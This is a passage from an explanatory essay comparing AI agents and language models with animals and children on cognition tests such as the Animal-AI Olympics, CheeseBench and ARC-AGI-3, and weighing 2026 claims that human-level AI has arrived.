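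The 300 tasks fall into ten categories. Each task has three versions that differ in small ways, such as the agent's starting position, for a total of 900 tests. The last column of the table gives the results of a 2022 comparison between children and AI agents on 40 of the tasks.

| Category | What it tests | Children and AI agents in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Food retrieval | Reaching food in an open arena | No significant difference |
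| Preferences | Choosing the better of several rewards | No significant difference |
| Obstacles | Getting round, over or through objects | Children better, and no agent passed on average |
| Avoidance | Reaching food without touching dangerous areas | Children better |
| Spatial reasoning | Working out where unseen food must be | Children better |
| Generalisation | Earlier tasks with new colours or shapes | Children better, and no agent passed on average |
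| Internal modelling | Earlier tasks with the lights going off | Children better |
| Object permanence | Remembering food that goes out of sight | Children better, and no agent passed on average |
| Numerosity | Choosing the larger number of rewards | Children better, and no agent passed on average |
| Causal reasoning | Using objects as tools | Children better, and no agent passed on average |

The most important rule was that developers could not see the test tasks before the competition ended. They knew every object that might appear and could build any training arenas they liked. According to *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020), a page by GoodAI, a sponsor of the competition, entrants received only the name of each category, a brief description of it, and their score in it.

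An experiment by Beyret and colleagues illustrates why the rule was needed. They trained one agent on simple mazes with a two-by-two layout, changing the details each time. It solved 99% of new mazes of that kind, 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of irregular mazes and only 41% of circular ones. Another agent trained among randomly placed walls, never in a maze. It solved only 64% of the two-by-two mazes but 39% of the circular ones, almost as many as the first agent. Someone who tested both agents only on two-by-two mazes would have greatly overestimated how much better the first was at finding its way.

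### A detour, step by step

In a detour task, the agent starts in front of a transparent wall with green food directly behind it. To reach the food, the agent has to turn away from it and go around the end of the wall. Psychologists use the task to test whether animals can suppress the urge to go straight for what they want.

For comparison, Crosby and colleagues wrote a simple program that adds up the colours on the left and right of its view and steers towards food and away from danger. It reaches food easily in an open arena. When the food is behind a transparent wall, the program turns to face it, drives into the wall and keeps pushing until time runs out. It passed none of the detour tests. The highest score by any competition entry was 31.1%.

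One success would not prove that an agent can plan a detour. It might have learned in training to slide along walls, or started at an angle that happened to take it past the end. Researchers guard against this by changing details that should not matter. The competition's winning agent, Trrrrr, had to get round a Y-shaped fence in two tests. It succeeded when the food was inside the Y and the agent outside, but failed when their positions were swapped. Anyone who saw only the first test would have credited it with an ability it probably lacked, as the crowds did with Clever Hans.

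### The 2019 competition

The Animal-AI Olympics competition drew more than 60 entries from around the world. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Denys Makoviichuk, who developed the agent Trrrrr, repeatedly designed training arenas, watched how it behaved and adjusted its training. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps.

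The best entries did well only on the easiest tasks. The highest score was 88.4% on simple Y-shaped mazes, where the agent chooses between two visible options, but only 25.6% on object permanence and 9.5% on tool use. Even these low scores were better than those of the simple steering program, which scored 0% on object permanence and 0.8% on tool use.

Some of the failures had little to do with the ability a task was meant to measure. In one group of tests, food rested on top of other objects or fell from above, and the agent had to work out how to get it. The better entries averaged 30.6%, below the steering program's 40.7%. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. These scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether the agents could have understood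 support and gravity.

### Children in the same arena

Beyret and colleagues wrote that humans scored close to 100% on the tests. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues checked this claim in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) by turning 40 of the tasks, four from each category, into an online game. They compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the competition's agents, excluding children and agents that failed half the food-retrieval tasks.

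On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. At least six children passed each of the 40 tasks, but the average child scored below the average pass mark, which makes "close to 100%" look like anthropofabulation. Older children did not do significantly better than younger ones. Experience with video games seemed to matter more than age, which suggests the scores partly measured skill with the controls.

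The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, scored higher than about 22% of the children. Both beat the average child on some of the tests in which the lights went off, but the agents had an advantage in these tests because they received their speed directly as numbers, while the children had to read it from the screen. In one test of delayed gratification, an agent could earn more by waiting for yellow food to roll down a ramp before taking the green. Ironbar passed and Trrrrr failed, but the results were reversed in a similar test in which the lights went off. Each agent had probably learned a habit that suited one version of the test rather than a general ability to wait.

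The agents also did much worse at reaching food in an open arena when the walls, floor and ceiling had unfamiliar colours, which should not matter to the task. Children coped better with such changes. The designers had numbered the ten categories in what they thought was increasing order of difficulty. The children's average scores fell steadily from the first category to the tenth, but the averages across all 30 agents showed no significant trend. What people find hard is therefore a poor guide to what these agents found hard. This is further evidence against a single ladder of intelligence, though it is not conclusive, because there were only ten categories and the two best agents did show a moderate decline.

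Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave the children twice as much time as the agents, after five adults in a trial run could not finish several of the tasks within the agents' limits. Firestone recommended this sort of adjustment, but a different time limit might have produced a different gap. The children played at home, where a parent or older sibling could have helped. They could also learn from one task to the next, which the agents could not. The gap on the harder categories is large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it. Even so, the result applies only to entries in one 2019 competition, and most of their developers did not disclose how they had trained them.

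### A newer agent

In a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023, last revised January 2025), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested a more recent system, Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. Dreamer-v3 had achieved leading results in the video game *Minecraft*. The researchers trained it for 25 million steps, starting with food retrieval and adding one category at a time.

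Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, ahead of a hand-written program in 27th place. Dreamer-v3 did better than an agent that acted at random in only four categories: food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling. PPO, an older and widely used learning method, would have come 61st, one place below the random agent.

Dreamer-v3 also had an advantage over the 2019 entries because its training included one of the three versions of every task. It had already practised a third of the 900 tests, and the rest were close variants. Its score therefore does not measure how it handles unfamiliar problems, and the prior practice makes its poor result more striking. Ironbar, the runner-up in 2019, did much better after only 20 million training steps and without seeing any of the tests. However, Ironbar's developer had designed training arenas specifically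 for the competition, and Voudouris, Slater and colleagues expect that more training or a better sequence of lessons would improve Dreamer-v3.

They also built a version of the chamber in which psychologists train rats to press a lever for food. The agent had to press a button, then collect the food that appeared. A hungry rat usually learns this within a few sessions. PPO had not learned to press the button after two million steps. Dreamer-v3 did learn, and did better when it began training right in front of the button, where an accidental press was likely. Trainers similarly bring a rat gradually closer to the desired behaviour.

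A sceptic can fairly cite these results to show that reinforcement learning at this modest scale was a slow and fragile way to acquire abilities that many animals have. The results are much weaker evidence about the systems companies were selling in 2026, which developers trained on far more data and by other methods. Researchers have since put language models in the same arena and given them tasks designed for rodents.

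### Which animals have taken the tests?

No non-human animals took part in any of these studies. The only living participants were the children and the five adults in the trial run. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues say that comparisons between AI and other animals "can only be indirect" for now, because the other animals did their tasks in the physical world. They hope that animals will eventually play the game with a joystick or touchscreen, or that someone will build a physical copy of the arena.

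The comparison with animals therefore relies on published experiments that resemble the tasks. The table lists some of the experiments Crosby and colleagues cite, along with the best result in the competition.

| Type of task | Animals in a similar published experiment | Highest score by any AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| Y-maze | Dairy cattle, red deer | 88.4% |
| Radial maze, with food at the end of each arm | Two species of shore fish | 51.9% |
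| Delayed gratification | Chimpanzees, an orangutan | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | Cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey | 44.4% |
| Detour | Dingoes | 31.1% |
| Object permanence | Chicks a few days old | 25.6% |
| Tool use | Great apes | 9.5% |

The table omits the animals' scores because they would not be comparable with the agents'. The red deer in the Y-maze were showing how much they disliked restraint, not looking for food, and the chicks were searching for an object they had become attached to after hatching. Nobody has found out how well a deer would do in the virtual arena.

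The children's results show how misleading an indirect comparison can be. In two of the tool-use tasks, the player had to use a hook-shaped block to drag food out of a dangerous area. Human babies can pull food towards them with a string at about 42 weeks old, and gorilla babies at about 26 weeks, so from the published studies alone we would have expected children of six to ten to find the task easy. They did badly at the virtual version, in which the player could not grasp or pull anything and the hook was so large that it was hard to see the whole scene at once. Since we would have been wrong about our own species, predictions about how a crow would do in the arena deserve even less confidence.

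There has also been some progress in testing animals in virtual worlds. Chimpanzees have learned to find hidden fruit in one, and capuchin monkeys have done memory tests in one. But the chimpanzees' world was different from the one used to test the agents, and according to Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, the researchers who built it did not try to test any AI models in it.

A sceptic who claims that machines cannot match a rat, or an optimist who claims that a machine has overtaken one, has the burden of naming the task and showing that it would be a fair test of both. The Animal-AI results do not meet this burden for either claim, because no rat has been tested in the Animal-AI arena.

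## Animal cognition tests given to language models

Comparing a language model with a rat requires translating the task for one of them, since a rat can't read and a model can't run through a maze. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) translated nine standard laboratory tasks for rats and mice into text and gave them to thirteen language models. The best model scored above Bugaud's estimate for rodents, so an optimist could cite the result as evidence that a machine has overtaken a rat.

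### Nine rodent tasks as text

In CheeseBench, each task is a grid of typed characters. Hash signs stand for walls, the letter G for a goal, and an arrow for the agent and the direction it faces. At each turn, the model receives the current grid and its last five observations and actions. It replies with up to eight moves, each a step forward, a left or right turn, or a pause. It can also write itself a note of up to 500 characters, which is its only longer-term memory.

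All nine tasks use the same prompt. It describes the model as an agent in a behavioural experiment, with instructions to collect as much reward as possible and general advice, such as repeating whatever earns a reward. The prompt never includes the goal of a task, so the model has to discover it by trial and error, as an animal does.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Estimated rodent success |
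|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find a hidden platform in a pool | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among several decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the correct arm of a five-armed maze | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the arm that holds the reward | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back into any | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | After a short delay, choose the option it has not just seen | 80% |
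| Operant chamber | Press the correct lever for food | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other compartment when a signal warns of a shock | 70% |
| Conditioned place preference | Come to prefer the chamber where it received rewards | 75% |

The rodent estimates average 78.9%, and an agent that acted at random scored 38.0%. Six of the thirteen models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 68.0%. The other seven were proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of them beat the rodent average: Claude Opus 4.7 with 86.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex with 82.2% each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 81.1%. The weakest, GPT-4.1, scored 55.6%, partly because it usually chose to stay where it was.

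### The radial arm maze and the shuttle box

The largest gap between the two groups of models was in the radial arm maze, where the agent must remember which arms it has already visited. The best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with 90% for Opus 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.7. Someone who had tested only the open-weight models could easily have concluded that language models cannot keep track of where they have been. Better-trained models overcame this weakness with the same prompt and notes, which is good evidence for Bugaud's inference that it is not built into this kind of network.

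The ranking was reversed in the shuttle box. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoided the shock in 95% of trials, while most of the proprietary models avoided it in 10% to 40%, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 60%. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models act more cautiously when rewards are unpredictable, and so learn too slowly for a trial that lasts only 50 steps. This explanation is a guess, and Bugaud recommends a separate study.

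Bugaud also tested a much simpler program that mainly keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards in which situations. It scored 100% in the shuttle box and 98% in the operant chamber, but 0% in every maze. This is more evidence against a single ladder of abilities, and we can therefore infer little from an overall score of 86.7% about which of a rodent's abilities a model has.

### Is Claude Opus 4.7 better than a rat?

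Bugaud estimated the rodent figures in CheeseBench from learning curves in published experiments, without testing any rats or mice. Those experiments often measured something other than success rate. In the water maze, for instance, the original researchers recorded how far mice swam before they reached the platform, and Bugaud converted this into an estimate of how often a mouse would reach it within a fixed limit. Bugaud describes all such figures as "order-of-magnitude reference points".

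Small choices change the rodent average. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that had not exercised avoided the shock only about 53% of the time. Using the second figure would lower the average to 77.0%. Bugaud used mice as the reference animals for seven of the nine tasks and rats for only the delayed choice task and the shuttle box. The shuttle box is where most of the proprietary models did badly.

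The models' scores are also uncertain. Bugaud drew each task in three ways: a map seen from above, a smaller map centred on the agent, and a rough first-person view. The headline score for each task uses whichever view gave the model its best result, which favours lucky runs. With ten trials per view, as most of the proprietary models had, a model with a 70% chance of success in every view would average about 82% in its best view. The open-weight models usually had about 50 trials per view, so luck raised their scores less, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

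According to Bugaud, using only the map seen from above lowers the headline scores by about 5 to 15 percentage points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodent average. Even without this drop, an average based on 90 trials has a margin of error of up to seven points, and Opus 4.7 led the rodents by less than eight.

Changing the interface can affect a CheeseBench score more than changing the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20% when it could plan sixteen moves at a time and 57% when its prompt contained one past observation instead of five. Bugaud concludes that CheeseBench measures a model together with its interface. But the model scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7% in three separate runs with the same default settings, so the interface may not explain the whole gap between 20% and 57%.

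Translating the tasks into text changes what some of them measure. A mouse in a water maze cannot see the platform and has to learn its location from landmarks around the pool. On the text map, the platform appears as a symbol, and a program that finds the symbol and computes the shortest path to it succeeds every time. A language model still has to infer that the symbol matters, but this is easier than the mouse's problem, especially for a model trained on many puzzles and computer programs. In the radial arm maze, the rodent estimate is for animals that collect all the food without revisiting an arm, while Bugaud's version does not explicitly penalize revisits.

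The comparison also favours the animals because the rodent estimates describe animals that had already trained for four to thirty sessions, whereas the models started each task without practice. On the other hand, the models' training data may have included descriptions of these experiments, which are among the best known in neuroscience.

It is therefore unclear whether Opus 4.7 would beat a mouse at any of these tasks under equal conditions. But the leading language models can often work out an unstated goal from rewards, at least in simple worlds drawn for them as text, so a sceptic can no longer say that language models are incapable of this.

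### When the model has to use pictures

Language models had done much worse two years earlier, when they had to find their way using images. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three of that year's leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the Animal-AI arena. Each model had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks that children had played in 2022. The model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, such as "turn 90 degrees, then go forward ten steps". After the script finished, the model received another picture.

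All three models passed some of the tests of food retrieval and of choosing between rewards, but few of the harder tests. The children did better in all ten categories, and the models never outscored the ten best agents from the 2019 competition. Those agents had trained specifically for the arena, but the children had seen only a two-minute video. Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt to give the models a similar introduction, but it made no consistent difference. In the three categories they tested, GPT-4o improved in two, while Gemini got worse in two.

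Some of the failures probably reflect the controls rather than a poor grasp of the physical world. A model that turned all the way around in one script never saw food that it passed halfway through the turn. Models often lined up with the food, just missed it and had to come back. Each script cost money, so the models were limited to 30 per test, while the children could adjust their course continuously until time ran out. Children would also have done worse under these constraints, though nobody in the study measured by how much.

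Newer models have improved, but later research suggests that they are still weak at spatial and visual tasks. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-5 set a new record on spatial tests but did far worse than people on some of them, such as working out how a scene looks from another viewpoint. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025) found that models that could process images struggled with tasks based on early childhood development in a simulated home. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) reports that current models perceive scenes well but still have trouble remembering where things are.

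CheeseBench shows a similar gap. When Bugaud gave the open-weight models pictures of the mazes instead of text, the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 68.0% to 43.0%. Bugaud blames poor picture quality. That may be right, but the computer scientist Mitchell reports the same pattern with the coloured grids of ARC in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 lecture. The AI systems that succeeded on ARC received each grid as a list of numbers, and they did much worse with images. A rat has to perceive the maze for itself, so a text version removes a large part of the rat's problem.

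### A reasoning test that wasps pass

If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara, then Ann is taller than Cara. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and they have tested it in species from rats to wasps. According to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, most of the animals tested do very well. The test suits language models because it doesn't require a body or eyesight.

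Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used it to argue that AI researchers should borrow the methods of animal psychology. They gave GPT-4o several versions, each with fewer verbal clues than the one before. The draft of *Position* that they submitted for review reports these results:

| Version of the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Letters, with a single step of inference | 100% |
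| Animal names in true order of size | 97% |
| Meaningless strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Words with no stated order, learned from feedback | 40% |

The last version is the closest to what animals do. Rane and colleagues arranged seven unrelated words in a hidden order and showed GPT-4o two neighbouring words at a time. It chose one, and they told it whether it was correct. It learned each pair within three to five trials. They then tested it on new pairs, such as the second and sixth words, and it did no better than chance.

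GPT-4o can also give a persuasive explanation of transitive inference when asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch between a model's statements and its actions a "knowing-doing gap".

Animals may not be using logic when they pass the test, which weakens a sceptic's claim that GPT-4o failed a test of logic that a wasp can pass. An animal could instead come to prefer the items that have been rewarded more often, or picture the items in a row. Research at Drake University's relational learning laboratory found that damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, impaired some pigeons at the task but not those that were relying on past rewards. Even members of one species can therefore pass in different ways. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, warns against assuming too quickly that other species share the human ability.

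The animals also learned through changes in their brains, whereas GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so it had to work everything out from the conversation. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small networks of the same general type on neighbouring pairs only. The networks learned to judge distant pairs correctly and came to represent the items as points along a line. Geerts and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers*, found that earlier training on tasks with an underlying structure helps such a network reason about new relations within its prompt. GPT-4o's failure therefore probably came from its training, and is weak evidence of a lasting barrier. The model also dates from 2024, and its result does not show how later models would do.

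### Outguessing an opponent

There is some evidence that dogs, crows, chimpanzees and gorillas take account of what others know or intend, which psychologists call mentalization. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested it with two games in which a player does well by predicting an opponent, in both cases a computer algorithm.

In one of the games, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while the employer decides whether to inspect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 67 human players earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, because it shirked about 95% of the time. But when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 0.556, so it was evidently more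 competent at the game than its first score indicated.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three opponents of increasing sophistication. The simplest did not reason about the player's thinking, while the most sophisticated took into account that the player was trying to predict it. GPT-5 won more points than people did against all three. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better.

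GPT-5 had two important advantages over people. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them. People also had only three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors, while GPT-5 had no time limit. Both advantages make it easier to find a pattern in an algorithm's choices. Sohail and colleagues say that their claims would be stronger if both sides had worked under the same limits.

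They also fitted mathematical models to the choices to infer how each player was reasoning. In the first game, the model that best fit both people and GPT-5 was one in which players anticipate how their own moves will influence the opponent. In simulations of new games, this model reproduced the human behaviour well. For GPT-5, it reproduced the earnings but not how often GPT-5 changed its choice, so GPT-5 may have reached similar results by another method.

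No animals played these games, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5 understands an opponent better than a crow or a chimpanzee does. Researchers have given people and language models the same experiments, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that the models reproduced some aspects of human thinking and differed greatly in others.

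### How much the results should move an estimate

An optimist can use these studies to answer anyone who says that machines must first reach the level of a rat. GPT-5 matched or beat people at two games of strategy, and the radial arm maze went from nearly unsolved to solved within a single set of models. But these results do little to raise the probability of human-level AI within ten years. Suppose a leading model had a 90% chance of passing the rodent average in CheeseBench if human-level AI was that near, and a 70% chance if it was not. Passing should then raise an estimate of 20% only to about 24%.

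The sceptic's evidence is no stronger. Suppose the failures in the Animal-AI arena in 2024 had a probability of 85% if human-level AI was near and 95% if it was far off, since clumsy controls would have caused many of them in either case. The same 20% estimate that human-level AI is near should then fall to about 18%. Current models' trouble with spatial memory is stronger evidence against the claim that human-level AI has already arrived.

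### What a fair test would need

A fair test has to give the animal and the machine the same task. This would be fairly easy for one of Bugaud's nine tasks, the delayed choice task, which laboratory rats already do on a touchscreen. One position lights up, and after a delay the rat has to touch a different one. Researchers could show the same images to a model that processes pictures and score the rat and the model by the same rule. They would have to choose the model's interface in advance, or try several on one set of trials and report results from a separate set, so that a lucky setting could not inflate the score.

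The same researchers should also test the animals. If the true success rates were 79% for the rats and 87% for the model, the researchers would need about 340 independent trials for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because repeated trials with one rat are not fully independent.

Matching the training of a rat and a language model is harder. The rat's instincts and lifetime of learning can never be made equivalent to the model's training text. Researchers can still give both the same number of rewarded trials and compare how quickly they improve, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. They can also make the task look unlike any published experiment, so that descriptions of mazes in the training text help the model little.

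Researchers would then have to rule out other explanations for a success. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules instead of looking for a match. In an example Mitchell gives with human babies, researchers reported in 2007 that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Another group then noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helpful scene, and found that the babies' choices followed the bouncing. The first group disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell says that such exchanges are common in psychology but rare in AI research.

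A similar follow-up to CheeseBench could remove the goal symbol from the water maze, so that a model had to find the platform from landmarks, and redraw the map with unfamiliar characters. If a model still found the platform as reliably as mice given as many practice trials in the same virtual maze, its supporters would have met the burden of showing that it matches a mouse at that task.

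## Benchmark trends and the 2026 claims that human-level AI has arrived

Companies report their AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. Between the summer of 2025 and September 2026, the best scores on some of the hardest benchmarks rose from about 5% or less to nearly 100%. During 2026, several academics and company executives claimed that human-level AI had arrived.

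### How fast the hard tests fell

In March 2026 the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's test. The earlier versions used coloured grids, but this one consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. People can solve all the games, but the best AI system at the time of release scored 0.50%.

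| Date in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In the spring, a blog post titled *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* compared GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% with the human baseline of 100%. The title was accurate, but most of the gap closed in about four months.

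GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the game to a model and passes back its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between calls, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

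Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large gain. The Standard harness is better for tracking a trend because it treats all models alike. There is a good case for using the higher score to judge what Astra can do, since a person playing these games also remembers what she was thinking a move ago.

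Progress on research-level mathematics was about as fast. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch had meanwhile corrected many of the problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can explain at most a small part of the rise.

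METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long its tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, this "50% time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

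### What an extrapolation has to assume

Anyone who extends one of these curves to predict human-level AI must assume that the trend will continue and that the measured quantity tracks intelligence closely enough for some value of it to mark the human level. People argue about the first assumption far more often than the second.

Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, would take seven doublings. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2027 at the faster rate and in late 2029 at the slower one. A sceptic can dispute both rates, but even if one holds, we still don't know whether a system that completes year-long software tasks half the time is human-level AI.

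Benchmark designers favour tasks that a computer can grade, because grading by hand is slow and expensive. Developers can also train systems on such tasks, since a computer can reward each correct answer automatically. Scores on these tasks may therefore rise much faster than a system's ability to do work whose quality is hard to check, such as managing a team. An optimist can answer that nobody could write software for a year without planning, remembering and correcting mistakes, which managers also need to do. This claim about how abilities depend on one another is plausible, but the benchmark trend does not provide evidence for it.

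Sceptics rely on the same assumption when they cite a low score. Unless ARC-AGI-3 measures something that human-level AI requires, the 0.43% score in May was not evidence that human-level AI was far off.

A benchmark also stops being informative once scores reach its limit. METR's "at least 16 hours" is consistent with progress having sped up or having begun to slow down just above 16 hours. Likewise, a future model much better than Astra cannot score much more than 99.9%.

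### How closely models resemble people

Progress has been slower on a measure of how closely models' answers match people's. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 258 psychology experiments from 100 published papers to 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments are about common sense, such as judging which of several people is to blame for an accident, guessing what someone wants, or predicting how objects will move. CogGym gives models and people the same instructions and questions, and does not score answers as right or wrong.

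The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between the average human answer and the model's average answer. It is 1 if the two have a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have none. Wu and colleagues split the human participants at random into two groups and compared them to find out how high a score to expect.

| Form of the experiment | Best model's R² | R² between groups of people |
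|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Image | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The models improved on CogGym over the two years, but much less steeply than on benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can train models on problems with checkable answers, which few CogGym questions have. If they are right, the steeper gains on the other benchmarks partly reflect which abilities are easy to train, which is a good reason not to treat those gains as measures of intelligence in general.

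CogGym measures likeness to people, not ability, so a model could score low because it reasons better than people do. Wu and colleagues checked for this in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that was not significant. The model also tended to resemble people more closely in experiments where it did better relative to them. These results count against the idea that models differ from people because they reason better, but 11 experiments are too few to settle the question for the other 247.

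The comparison with 0.93 may also understate how typical the models are. That figure comes from comparing the averages of whole groups, and a single person would usually agree less closely with the group. A model could therefore fall well short of 0.93 and still be as typical as an ordinary participant. But R² can also overstate how closely a model matches people. If people rate the blame in three cases as 2, 4 and 6 and a model rates it as 5, 6 and 7, R² is a perfect 1 although none of the ratings match.

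A sceptic who uses CogGym to argue that human-level AI has not arrived has to explain why such an AI must resemble people. This is easy for tasks like negotiation, because a machine with poor insight into human judgments would be bad at anticipating how others will judge an offer. Resemblance hardly matters for tasks like proving theorems. CogGym's physical reasoning experiments help the sceptic most, because many of them have objectively correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average R² on the video versions was only 0.24.

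### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim in 2023, predicting that people would come to see the language models of the time as the first true examples of AGI, much as they now see the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. But Chen and his colleagues had much stronger test results to cite.

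They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They do not require perfection, mastery of every domain, humanlike thinking, or superhuman abilities.

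Chen and his colleagues then describe a "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

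Most of the comment answers objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of the answers.

| Objection | Answer by Chen and his colleagues |
|---|---|
| Language models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent |
| They do not set their own goals | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent |
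| They have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They state falsehoods confidently | People also have false memories and biases |
| They need too much data to learn | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year |

The comment's method puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. If a gold medal and a good conversation are enough for us to call a person intelligent, anyone who requires more evidence for a machine has to explain why.

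### Does the same evidence prove the same thing?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin explained in a comment at Daily Nous that what we should infer from a person's answer to a hard question depends partly on what else we know about her, such as that she has a human brain and is not cheating with a phone. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A glance is usually enough to recognise an apple, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

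Likelihood ratios can express his point. Suppose that anyone or anything with broad human abilities has an 80% chance of passing a certain hard exam. A person without broad abilities might have a 1% chance, because in people these abilities usually occur together, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 80. A machine without broad abilities might have a 50% chance, because developers can train it for that kind of exam, so its pass has a ratio of only 1.6. A person who treats the two passes differently for this reason is not biased against machines.

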